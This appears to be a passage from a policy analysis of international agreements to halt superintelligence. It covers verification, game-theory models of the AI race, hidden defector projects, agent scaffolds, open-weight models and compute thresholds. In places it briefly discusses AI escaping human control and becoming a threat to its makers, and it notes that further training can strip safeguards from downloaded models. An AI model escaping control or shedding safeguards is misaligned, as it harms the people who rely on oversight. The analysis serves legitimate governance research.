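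Another commenter, who worked on the scenario, suggests a compromise in which governments heavily restrict the supply of chips and accept that algorithms will keep improving. That improvement would be slower because researchers would have less compute for experiments. He thinks this alone would gain 15 to 30 years in many cases.

Plan A also lets more companies and countries catch up with the leaders, which increases the number of possible defectors. Kokotajlo accepts this because he thinks it would be terrible if a few companies or governments controlled all the most powerful AI.

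There is some disagreement about what the US could achieve alone. Scher and colleagues think a US pause would gain about six months. According to 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo now thinks the US should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argues that Chinese developers depend heavily on American advances, so slowing the US would slow China too. The six-month figure may measure how far behind China is, but it does not measure how fast Chinese developers would advance without American work to learn from.

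Still, the two camps are closer than they appear from this list. Plan A includes a long halt, "Plan S", among its alternatives, and Kokotajlo says Plan S "might even be better than Plan A".

### Sharing secrets to approve the next step

Carlsmith distinguishes "red-lighting", which means stopping dangerous development, from "green-lighting", which means approving the next step once it is safe enough. A halt mostly requires red-lighting, while Plan A requires green-lighting every time the two governments raise the ceiling. Carlsmith thinks a good regime should provide for both, partly because countries are less likely to join an agreement that offers no way to resume development. He also doubts that governments could sustain a complete halt for decades.

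Green-lighting is fairly straightforward within one country. A company gives the regulator a *safety case*, an argument with evidence that its next system will be safe enough. The safety case may contain trade secrets, but the regulator does not compete with the company and can keep them from its rivals.

Reviewing safety cases is much harder between rival countries. Suppose the US wants to train a more capable model and submits its safety case to an international body. The inspectors would have to study the American methods to judge the case, and some inspectors may be Chinese or secretly working for China. The US would have to assume that everything it showed them would reach Beijing. If China also had a hidden project, each review would help that project catch up and so shorten the time for which the agreement could work.

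One solution is for countries to share their methods freely, but the leading country would have to give up its lead in algorithms, and Carlsmith expects its security services to resist. Another solution is to approve nothing. Carlsmith also mentions, only as a possibility, that AI could help by checking a safety case without revealing the methods behind it.

Under Plan A, developers would publish their research, so inspectors would have few secrets to steal. China would gain from this, which is one reason it might agree and the US might refuse. The MIRI draft mostly avoids the problem. Inspectors from both countries would see all the code and data for training runs in the monitored range, but those runs would be small and use only approved methods. The problem would return when governments wanted to end the halt, because someone would then have to decide whether a much more powerful system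 was safe.

### Concentrated power

A coalition could avoid sharing secrets by imposing restraint on its rivals without giving them a say, as in Amodei's entente. Carlsmith worries most that this and some other forms of restraint would put too much power in too few hands. In the US, the aviation regulator certifies that aircraft are safe but does not build them. No neutral international body exists to do the same for AI. Governments may therefore be drawn towards a single joint AI project, or towards letting one country become strong enough to enforce the rules on everyone. Whoever controlled the project or that country would have unprecedented power.

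Enforcing limits on algorithms could make this worse. Governments can watch large data centres without watching most people, but to be highly confident that no small group anywhere was doing forbidden research, they would need a surveillance system that Carlsmith calls "extremely scary". He also worries that democracies could lose their lead to authoritarian countries during a slowdown, and thinks people concerned about AI safety have often been unwilling to admit this.

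Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse some of the powers in their draft, such as tracking researchers and bringing chips together in monitored sites, but argue that the race carries a far greater risk of authoritarianism. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its makers, perhaps one to ten people would control it, with very little to stop them from ruling permanently. A halt would prevent this and give countries time to prepare better institutions. They add that governments already inspect nuclear plants and restrict the publication of nuclear research. They also argue that narrow powers, international control and transparency would reduce the scope for abuse.

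This is a good reply to anyone who would otherwise let the race continue, but it is less convincing to someone who wants a shorter or less intrusive agreement. Under the draft, the US and China could amend the treaty for every member by agreeing with each other. Any country that objected could leave only by giving up its large clusters. Plan A is better in this respect because each country would regulate its own companies and many of them would have advanced AI. However, two governments would still control nearly all the world's AI chips.

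Carlsmith thinks that a large coalition could probably prevent anyone from building catastrophic AI for at least a few years by controlling compute and tightening the limits as algorithms improve. Those years would also be the most valuable for alignment research. But MIRI thinks a few years may not be enough, and a halt lasting decades would require governments to monitor researchers much more closely.

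## Whether restraint pays when rivals also restrain

A government might keep to a halt on superintelligence because it prefers to hold back as long as its rivals do the same, or because it wants to build but fears punishment. In the first case inspectors have to reassure it that its rivals are complying, and in the second somebody has to threaten it. If we know what each side thinks it would gain and lose, we can tell the two cases apart using game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

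### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

In the *prisoner's dilemma*, police question two suspects separately. Each does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, so they betray each other and end up worse off than if both had kept silent. Two countries deciding whether to build superintelligence might face the same problem. Each cell below lists the country's own payoff first and its rival's second.

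| | Rival restrains | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Country restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Country builds | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Building gives the country 4 instead of 3 if the rival restrains, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival builds. Both therefore build and get 1 each, although they would have had 3 each if both had restrained.

In the *stag hunt*, two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but either can catch a hare alone. A hunter who waits for the stag while the other chases a hare goes hungry. Lowering the payoff for building alone from 4 to 2 turns the first table into a stag hunt.

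| | Rival restrains | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Country restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Country builds | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now the country does best to restrain if its rival restrains, and to build if its rival builds. Two outcomes are therefore stable (*Nash equilibria*), meaning that neither country can gain by changing course alone. Both countries prefer the one in which neither builds.

In the prisoner's dilemma, an agreement works only if the expected penalty for cheating, given the chance of being caught, is more than the 1 point a country gains by cheating. In the stag hunt, a country that trusts its rival to restrain has no reason to cheat, so it needs evidence of the rival's restraint rather than a threat of punishment. If it thinks the rival will restrain with probability $p$, it expects $3p$ from restraint and $2p + (1-p)$ from building, so restraint is the better choice when $p$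 is above 50%.

### Carlsmith's example

Carlsmith thinks people often assume a prisoner's dilemma when the AI race may be closer to a stag hunt. In his example, the risk of extinction is 50% if a country builds superintelligence first and 60% if its rival does. If neither rushes, the risk is 10%, and the resulting world order is somewhere between the ones each country would lead.

If the rival rushes, the country should rush too, because getting there first means both a lower risk and a better world order. But if the rival restrains, rushing raises the risk of extinction from 10% to 50%. If extinction has a value of zero, an order the country leads has value $L$, and a shared order has value $M$, then the expected value is $0.5L$ for rushing and $0.9M$ for restraint. Rushing is therefore better only if the country values an order it leads more than 1.8 times as much as a shared one.

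Carlsmith does not put numbers on the world orders. Suppose the country values its own at 1, a shared one at 0.75 and its rival's at 0.5, and is sure to get there first if it rushes, whether or not its rival does. Its payoffs are then as follows.

| | Rival restrains | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Country restrains | 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675 | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 |
| Country rushes | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 |

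Restraint is the better choice against a restrained rival, but a country that restrains alone gets the worst result in the table. It should restrain only if

$$0.675p + 0.2(1-p) > 0.5,$$

which means it must be about 63% sure that its rival is restraining.

The threshold depends on how the country expects a race to go. If two rushing countries each had an even chance of winning, the country's expected payoff from the race would be only 0.35, and 46% confidence would be enough. So a country that is confident of winning needs more reassurance than one that might lose. A country also needs more if it fears its rival's victory. If it thought a world led by its rival was no better than extinction, the threshold would rise from 63% to 74%.

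### What verification has to supply

Suppose the country is at first 40% sure that its rival is restraining. It sends inspectors who would find a secret project 62% of the time and never raise a false alarm. In 100 such situations, the rival would be restraining in 40 and rushing in 60. The inspectors would expose about 37 of the 60 and find nothing in the other 63 situations. The rival is restraining in 40 of those 63, so a clean inspection raises the country's confidence to just over 63%, which is enough to make restraint the better choice. If the country had started at 20%, it would need inspectors who could find about 85% of secret projects for a clean inspection to justify restraint.

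In a stag hunt, an agreement can therefore survive even if verification is far from perfect. But a false alarm could lower a country's confidence in its rivals' restraint below the threshold it needs to keep restraining itself, and so start a race that nobody wanted.

Confidence also depends on what governments say about each other. Carlsmith warns that if each side announces that the other will obviously cheat, the prediction can be self-fulfilling. He also worries about research on algorithms, which is much harder to monitor than chips. Each country might expect the others to continue this research in secret and so do the same, even if all of them believed it could lead to extinction.

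### A leader who thinks the risk is small

A leader facing the same choice might instead believe the risk is 5% if either country rushes and 1% if neither does. If the rival restrains itself, this leader does better by rushing when $0.95L > 0.99M$, which requires valuing leading only about 4% more than sharing.

With the same values as before, rushing against a restrained rival gives 0.95 and restraint gives 0.74. If both countries rush and have an even chance of winning, each expects 0.71. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because both would slightly rather restrain together than race, but each would cheat if it could. Proof that the rival is restraining would therefore not persuade this leader to restrain. To deter cheating, the agreement would have to reduce a cheat's expected value by more than 0.21. If inspectors caught half of all cheats, the penalty would have to exceed 0.42, or over two-fifths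 of the value of leading the world.

A leader who also felt sure of winning would expect 0.95 from a race and so would have no reason to sign. Carlsmith notes that such an actor makes the situation worse than a prisoner's dilemma, because it does not even want everyone to slow down.

| What the leader believes | Payoff from rushing and winning | Payoff if both restrain | Confidence in the rival needed for restraint to pay |
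|---|---|---|---|
| 90% risk if either rushes, 10% if neither does | 0.10 | 0.675 | 8% |
| Carlsmith's example | 0.50 | 0.675 | 63% |
| 5% risk if either rushes, 1% if neither does | 0.95 | 0.74 | No level is enough |

One unworried leader is enough to start a race between two countries. If the rival's leader holds the 5% view, a country that accepts Carlsmith's numbers will expect the rival to rush. Its best response is then to rush too, even though it believes the race has at least a 50% chance of killing everyone.

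### Where the switch comes

If we keep the values above and a 10% risk when nobody rushes, the game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt when the country thinks its own rush would carry a risk of about 33%. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post by a philosophy teacher on the forum LessWrong, puts the switch much lower. Let $W$ be how much better winning is than nobody building, let $D$ be how much worse extinction is than nobody building, and let $q$ be the risk. Building against a restrained rival pays if $(1-q)W > qD$, so the switch comes at

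$$q = \frac{W}{W+D}.$$

If extinction is nine times as bad as leading is good, a 10% risk is enough to make the race a stag hunt, and if it is 99 times as bad, 1% is enough. In the worked example, extinction was three times as bad, since leading was worth 0.25 more than sharing and extinction 0.75 less. Two leaders who agree about the risk can therefore still be in different games if one wants to lead much more than the other.

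The post replies to the writer Hunter Ash, who argues that deterrence fails unless the risk is "well north of 50%", because a country that held back could lose everything to a rival that built in secret. But the formula does not include how bad losing is. A country that fears losing needs more trust in its rival before it holds back, as the 74% figure showed, but that fear gives it no reason to cheat on a rival it knows is restraining.

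One commenter makes the better objection that superintelligence might cure ageing, so building it quickly could determine whether an individual decision-maker dies or lives almost indefinitely. If that made winning as good as extinction is bad, the switch would come at 50%. The post's author replies that government leaders are not thinking about life extension, although heads of AI companies might be.

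### Rewards, timing and unequal rivals

Cheating also has to improve a country's chance of winning enough to outweigh the added danger. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research institute RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two countries that each choose between a normal and an accelerated pace. They assume that one of the two will build AGI. The first to do so gets $A$ and the other gets $B$, and if either accelerates, both lose $c$ because of the added danger. When only one accelerates, the slower country still has a chance $x$ of finishing first, which is less than a half. Accelerating alone therefore gains a country $(0.5-x)(A-B)$ before subtracting $c$, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma if this gain is more than $c$.

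For example, if finishing first is worth 10, finishing second is worth 4 and the slower country has a 25% chance of winning, a country gains 1.5 by accelerating. A shared loss of 1 would leave the countries in a prisoner's dilemma, while a loss of 2 would put them in a game like the stag hunt. Governments could also move from the first game to the second by sharing the benefits of AGI, which raises $B$.

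In a second version, the countries choose again each round until one of them builds AGI. If one cheats, a rival can punish it by accelerating in later rounds. This threat works best while AGI seems distant and steady progress brings large benefits in the meantime. It weakens as AGI gets closer, because few rounds may be left to carry it out.

RAND's model starts the two countries level, whereas *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a frontrunner and a laggard. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and pausing carries none, but a country that pauses moves more slowly, though it can still win. The paper measures the harm from a catastrophe relative to the benefit of winning safely, which it sets at 1. For two evenly matched countries in a winner-takes-all race, with little uncertainty about what their capabilities can achieve, the paper's formulas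 imply that both race if the harm is below about 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9 they are in a stag hunt, where each does best to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races. Above 8.9, each pauses even if the other races.

The results are less encouraging when one country is ahead. Suppose the frontrunner would win 90% of the time if both followed the same policy. If the harm from catastrophe is between about 1 and 3.7, the frontrunner pauses whatever its rival does, and the laggard races to overtake it. Roussel and colleagues call this "Subversion". A laggard can share the frontrunner's view of the danger and still race, because it has more to gain from the extra speed. Sharing benefits helps here too. If the winner's advantage falls from 1 to 0.7, the game between evenly matched countries becomes a stag hunt when the harm reaches 0.8 instead of 1.6.

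*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also written for RAND, similarly finds that adding accumulating existential risks to a model of the race could allow cooperation.

### How much safety the racers give up

If countries do race, the danger depends on how many precautions they drop. Much of this work builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which $n$ teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability between 0 and $\mu$ and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster.

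A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a safe AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and $1-e$ if another team builds a safe AI, where $e$ is the team's *enmity*. A team does not mind who wins when $e$ is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when $e$ is 1.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety level by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$, its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and winning instead of losing is worth $se$ to it. But it already had a $1/n$ chance of winning, so it also adds $\varepsilon/n$ to the chance that its own AI causes a disaster. The two effects balance when

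$$s = \frac{\mu}{en},$$

and the risk of disaster is $1-s$. If $\mu$ is at least $en$, the teams take every precaution and the risk is zero. A large $\mu$ means that skill matters much more than cutting corners, which makes the race safer.

Armstrong and colleagues then work out the risk when each team knows its own capability, and when every team knows everyone's. With $\mu = 1$, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

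| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Less enmity always makes the race safer, and more teams usually make it more dangerous. But more teams can make it safer when each team knows only its own capabilities and skill matters a lot. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. With $\mu = 4$ and enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%.

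Surprisingly, the teams are safest when none of them knows any team's capabilities, including its own. When teams know all the capabilities, the leader can take precautions if it is far ahead but drops them if a rival is close behind. However, when enmity is low and skill matters little, it can be safer for every team to know all the capabilities than for each to know only its own, as the bottom two rows show.

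Armstrong and colleagues' result is not in itself an argument against inspections, because it concerns information about how *capable* a rival is, in a model where no team can agree to stop. An inspector reports whether a rival is *keeping an agreement*, which is the information that makes restraint possible in a stag hunt. The result matters more for inspections that also reveal how far a rival has got. A country that learned its rival was only a few months behind might take fewer precautions if the agreement later collapsed.

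### If winning is also losing

In Tegmark's "suicide race", from *The Hopium Wars*, even the winner loses. If loss of control were certain, rushing would be worth nothing whatever the rival did, so a country would lose nothing by restraining alone and would need neither trust nor a treaty. With a 90% risk, as in the first row of the table of beliefs, it would need to be only 8% sure that its rival would also restrain itself. Tegmark's conclusion follows almost directly from his estimate of the risk. A commenter on his essay suggests that the real disagreement is over whether loss of control is worse or more likely than permanent authoritarian rule.

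In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) try to reach a similar conclusion from two assumptions made by people who want the US to race: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and understand this. Katzke and Futerman argue that if both assumptions hold, racing would be dangerous in three ways. A nuclear-armed rival that expected to lose its deterrent might attack the project. An AI able to defeat every army would be a mortal threat to its own makers if they lost control of it. Whoever controlled it could also overthrow democracy at home.

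They take no position on how likely loss of control is, but they argue that the military assumption makes it more likely. A country could gain a decisive advantage only if its AI improved too fast for others to catch up. Researchers would then have very little time to find new methods of control, and the old ones might not work on a system many times more capable.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a "trust dilemma", or stag hunt. In their illustration, each country gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a country does better on average by cooperating if it thinks its rival is more than about 11% likely to cooperate. This fits their claim that verification could be far from perfect and still be good enough.

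But another of their examples shows how much this depends on the probabilities. Suppose the US thinks there is a 10% chance that it would lose control of its own superintelligence. If it holds back, it thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build one, and it considers Chinese dominance as bad as extinction. The US will then build. It would hold back only if it were more than 90% sure that China would not build one, even though in this example the US gains nothing from leading except protection from Chinese dominance.

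The argument is weakest where it assumes that a leader who understands the military value of superintelligence will also fear losing control of it. A leader could see the value without sharing the fear. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom Katzke and Futerman cite as an advocate of racing, takes safety risks seriously and still thinks an agreement would be unstable, because the prize is too great and the agreement too easy to break. Katzke and Futerman also say that concentrating power at home would harm the country, but a president or general who expected to hold that power might welcome it.

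Some leaders might accept the risk knowingly. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang about the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". Officials who think that way might tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control rather than fall behind a rival. Their enmity, as *Racing to the Precipice* uses the term, would be above 1, a case Armstrong and colleagues leave out of their model.

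### What leaders appear to believe

In RAND's model, both countries have the same view of the risk, and Roussel and colleagues leave differing beliefs to future work. Actual leaders' beliefs therefore matter a great deal, but the evidence about them is mostly indirect.

The heads of the leading Western AI companies generally accept that there is a danger. According to *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, Amodei and Musk have both put the probability of catastrophe at 10% or more. Altman has called it "not zero", and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has said it is probably not negligible. A 10% risk is enough for a stag hunt if extinction is nine times as bad as winning is good, but the values used earlier require a much higher risk, 33%. These companies keep building, but this does not show which game they are in, because people who do not trust each other also build in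 a stag hunt.

The US government sounds much less worried. Rendall and colleagues report that in September 2026 President Trump declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and insisted that the US would stay ahead of China. They find that his administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned, and that it cites the danger of losing ground as a reason not to regulate. Such statements are weak evidence of what Trump believes, since a leader who was privately afraid might still sound confident in front of a rival. But they affect what China expects the US to do, which in a stag hunt matters almost as much as what he believes.

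American policy has not always matched the speeches about winning a race. The US has allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

Rendall and colleagues write that China does not appear to be racing to superintelligence, at least in public. President Xi Jinping mentioned the risk of losing control of AI in a recent speech, although it is hard to know how much weight to give this. Roussel and colleagues, however, cite critics of a moratorium who point to Alibaba, whose chief executive announced a roadmap towards superintelligence backed by more than US$53 billion. This is stronger evidence of the company's ambitions than of the government's. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if Americans keep insisting that a race is under way.

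Roussel and colleagues argue that the world is coming to see the risk as larger. They cite open letters from leading researchers, the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023, and the safety institutes that governments set up afterwards. A February 2026 survey by the Pew Research Center also found that 63% of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly and 2% said too slowly. None of this measures how large a risk the people in charge believe they are taking, and the American statements of September 2026 suggest that official concern can fall as well as rise. Roussel and colleagues also point out that politicians compete with each other at home. A president who faces an election in two years may care more about falling behind now than about a catastrophe later.

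In Transformer's interview *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), Bengio says that an international agreement is in countries' "rational interest" and that he becomes more optimistic about one as evidence of the dangers builds up. Rendall and colleagues are less sure that leaders will respond in time, because politicians with no experience of superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. The evidence most likely to persuade them would come from AI systems that had already become dangerous.

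## How little a defector would need

A defector can get a forbidden agent either by training a new, more capable model, which takes a great many chips, or by turning an existing model into an agent, which mostly takes software. Game-theory models of the race leave out this difference by treating building as a single step that any country can take. A ban on agents has to prevent both methods, while a halt on superintelligence mainly has to prevent new training, as long as existing models are too weak to be very dangerous as agents.

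### Turning an existing model into an agent

A language model produces some text and then stops. To turn it into an agent, a programmer writes a program called a *scaffold*, which gives the model a goal and a list of possible actions, such as searching the web or running a command. The scaffold then runs the loop that Bengio and colleagues describe, carrying out each action the model proposes and feeding back the result, until the model reports that it has finished or spending reaches a limit. A scaffold can also save notes so that the model can continue a task too long for it to process at once. A simple scaffold takes a few hundred lines of code and leaves the model unchanged.

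A model that has only learned to answer questions often makes a poor agent, because it loses track of the goal or repeats an action that has already failed. Developers correct this with *reinforcement learning*, in which they give the model many tasks that a computer can grade automatically, such as repairing a program until it passes its tests, and adjust the model so that successful sequences of actions become more likely.

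This further training usually needs much less compute than training the original model. DeepSeek used it to turn its V3 model into R1, which works through a problem in steps before answering. V3 took about $3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, and Scher and colleagues estimate that R1 took about $4 \times 10^{24}$ in total, so V3 accounts for roughly three-quarters of R1's compute.

Further training can also add a lot of capability. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after *pretraining*, the long first stage of training. After further training, they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capability tests. OpenAI's o3 scored 149 and its GPT-4.5 scored 137, although GPT-4.5 had done better in pretraining. Anthropic tested the models under different settings, so the smaller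 gaps may not mean much.

The largest private cluster that the MIRI draft would allow is sixteen H100s. At full output, it would take about ten weeks to perform $10^{23}$ operations, the most further training the draft permits on an existing model, and nearly 200 years to perform $10^{26}$. A defector that starts from an existing model also avoids the cost of making one. Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, reported that Anthropic told him Claude 3.7 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train (quoted in Willison, 2025).

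Converting a model into an agent with a scaffold cannot give it knowledge it lacks, and a short period of further training can add only a limited amount. The defector must also run the agent, and each copy uses chips for as long as it works. Someone with a few chips can run a few agents, whereas a large data centre might run hundreds of thousands.

### What open-weight models change

A defector looking for a model to convert doesn't have to steal one, because developers have already published the weights of many capable models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, for example, took about $5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP to train, according to Scher and colleagues, five times the ceiling their draft would set for new training. Small models run on ordinary computers. In November 2026 Willison was using Qwen 3.8 27B, a Chinese model with 27 billion parameters, on his laptop.

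Companies have also built products on these models. Airbnb's chief executive, for example, said in 2025 that the company used Qwen.

A ban on all agents could stop companies from selling them, but it could not stop a determined person from making one at home with a downloaded model, a scaffold and a decent computer. Further training can also remove the developer's safeguards. Homemade agents are a serious problem for a broad ban, but a much less serious one for a halt on superintelligence, because the public model's capability still limits any agent made from it.

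However, open-weight releases keep raising the level from which any defector can start. If governments had agreed on a halt in early 2025, the best public models would have been far weaker than those people can download now. The plan of Bengio and colleagues to keep improving non-agentic AI also depends on keeping the weights secure, because anyone with enough chips to run a highly capable Scientist AI could put a scaffold around it if its weights were released or stolen.

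### Catching up with a frozen frontier

A defector that wants a model more capable than the public ones has to train it. How long this takes depends on the defector's share of the compute and on how fast algorithms improve. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* includes better data and training techniques in *algorithmic progress*, along with better algorithms.

Suppose an agreement freezes the frontier at models that took $C$ operations to train, and a defector can manage only a share $s$ of that. If efficiency improves by a factor $g$ each year, then after $t$ years a model as good as the frozen ones takes only $C/g^t$ operations. The defector catches up when $C/g^t = sC$, which gives

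$$t = \frac{\ln(1/s)}{\ln g}.$$

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of threefold a year for $g$. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates about sixfold. A LessWrong post, *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, suggests that the compute needed to match a capability someone else has already reached falls far faster. The years needed are as follows.

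| Defector's share of the compute | Threefold a year | Sixfold a year | Sixtyfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.1 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| 1% | 4.2 | 2.6 | 1.1 |
| 0.25% | 5.5 | 3.3 | 1.5 |

A defector with a hundredth of the compute needs only twice as long as one with a tenth, so cutting a defector's chips delays it less than one might expect. Raising the yearly rate from threefold to sixfold shortens every delay by nearly 40%.

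A participant in the discussion of the sixtyfold estimate adds that training compute used to be a good guide to the resources needed to reach a given capability, but that this changed with reasoning models, which can use a lot of compute when they answer. A defector might therefore train a model with little compute and still lack the chips to get much work out of it.

The formula's waits look too long for a rival that builds openly. MIRI estimated only about six months for a US pause. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* expected China to be three to six months behind, even though the US had five times as much compute. With a 20% share, the formula gives a wait of a year and a half at the threefold rate and eleven months at the sixfold rate.

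AI Futures Project explains the gap partly by how countries divide their chips. When it wrote, Google had about 15% of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI had 5–10% and DeepSeek had barely 1%. A country that pooled its chips in one project could match a single American company even if it had far fewer chips than the United States overall. An open rival can also keep buying chips, whereas the formula holds the rival's compute fixed. If the rival's compute doubled each year while algorithms improved threefold, its effective compute would grow sixfold a year. The rival can also learn from the leader's published work.

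China would have plenty of compute to pool. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that it has about 2.8 million H100-equivalents (90% range 1.8 to 4.8 million), roughly an eighth of the world's compute. Six months is therefore a reasonable guide to how little the US would gain by stopping alone while China carried on, but not to how long a small hidden project would take under a worldwide halt. Scher and colleagues add that it is unclear how long anyone would need to get from the current frontier to superintelligence.

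### Why Plan A's authors expect a longer wait

Plan A estimates that a hidden project would need more than a decade to become decisive. In one branch of its scenario, the project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, while the world has about 200 million at the start of 2029. For that 0.25% share, the formula gives between three and a half and five and a half years at the two lower rates.

Part of the difference arises because the formula gives the time to match a frontier frozen at the 2029 models. In the scenario, legal developers keep improving their models until the mid-2030s, mostly by using more chips. So a hidden project would have to go well beyond the 2029 models to gain a decisive advantage, and it could not copy the extra chips.

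The formula also assumes the same yearly gain in efficiency regardless of how many chips a project has. But researchers find better algorithms by training models and comparing the results, so a project with few chips can try fewer ideas. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms, but still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research (*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026). If a shortage of chips halved a project's rate of progress, efficiency would rise about 1.7-fold a year instead of threefold, and the wait in the bottom row of the table would grow from 5.5 years to about 11.

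In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Peter Barnett, a co-author of the MIRI draft, estimated the compute used to develop 36 pretraining improvements in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Among the improvements that took significant resources, the amount needed doubled every year. If that continued, a project with a fixed number of chips would find it harder each year to make discoveries of this kind. But other improvements took few resources, and Barnett concludes that caps on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. This supports the MIRI draft's decision to restrict research as well as chips.

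Plan A estimates around a 10% chance that a hidden project reaches the level of top human experts undetected before 2040, and about a 50% chance that the deal itself collapses or weakens badly by then.

The AI Futures Project is quite uncertain about the size of a hidden project, and its post *Additional research for Plan A* says that team members had different intuitions about it. In a comment on the post, a reader quotes the team's estimate that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute if it started a year before the deal. The median was about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance that someone finds them. That is three times the number in the scenario, but it shortens the formula's wait by only a year at the threefold rate.

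The timing of the deal may matter more, because a hidden project would keep whatever AI tools existed when the deal began. One reply in the discussion says hidden projects become much more worrying if the deal starts after AI has begun to automate AI research. *My picture of the present in AI*, written earlier in 2026, estimated that AI tools had made research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.6 times as fast, up from 1.4 times at the start of the year.

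### If a better algorithm reaches the hidden project

A hidden project could also use algorithms that other people discover. Plan A requires developers to publish their research, and acknowledges that a new paradigm would go straight to any hidden project. It would therefore steer legal developers towards getting most of their progress from larger training runs. Governments would also favour algorithmic improvements that are hard to copy, such as huge libraries of practice tasks for reinforcement learning, or that work only with a lot of compute.

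Improvements of the latter kind are called *scale-dependent*. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which a "mixture of experts" design, which uses only part of the model for each word, makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of $10^{20}$ FLOP but four times as efficient in a run of $10^{25}$. A small project would gain much less from reading about the design than a large one. In the discussion of Plan A, one commenter guesses that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale. If so, publication would help a hidden project less than the raw rate of progress suggests. A project with 500,000 H100-equivalents is small compared with the rest of the world, but it could perform $10^{25}$ operations in a few hours, so it would get the full benefit in Davidson's example.

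A discovery that needed little compute would be more dangerous. The critic of the AI Futures Project's plan who fears superintelligence on modest hardware quotes the researcher Steven Byrnes, who expects tens of thousands of actors around the world to be able to train superintelligence from scratch once the right paradigm is known. In that case, limiting chips or counting data centres would not help much.

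Another reader argues that the human brain shows such an algorithm is possible. The reader estimates that a brain performs about $10^{15}$ operations per second, about as many as one H100. By that estimate, a project with 1.5 million H100-equivalents would have enough computing power for at least 1.5 million brains. If it found an algorithm as efficient as the brain's, it could have a very large and fast workforce.

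A defender of Plan A replies that sudden improvements of this kind, at a scale far below the frontier, have been rare. People have thought about brain-like designs for a long time without success, which suggests that the problem is hard. The brain is good evidence that an efficient algorithm exists, but the past record is a better guide to how soon anyone will find it. However, people did nearly all the research behind that record. AI now does a growing share, so the past record probably makes such discoveries look rarer than they will be.

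### What Kaplan's figures do to fixed thresholds

Many proposals set their limits in FLOP because they assume that dangerous models need enormous training runs. Kaplan disclosed on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than $10^{26}$ FLOP to train. He added that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high.

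Only days earlier, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, had associated leading models with roughly $10^{27}$ FLOP. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he was objecting to a proposed safety threshold of $10^{25}$, which he thought would burden small developers and help rich ones. The two figures may describe different models, but a regulator who believed Sacks's figure and set a limit of $3 \times 10^{26}$ would have missed most of Anthropic's 2026 releases.

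Ten thousand H100s could perform $10^{26}$ operations in just under four months at full output, or in about eight months at a more realistic 50%. The chips would cost around 310 million US dollars at 2025 prices, which many governments and large companies could afford. A run of $10^{27}$ operations would take ten times as many chips or ten times as long. The hidden project in Plan A, with its 500,000 H100-equivalents, could perform $10^{26}$ operations in less than a week.

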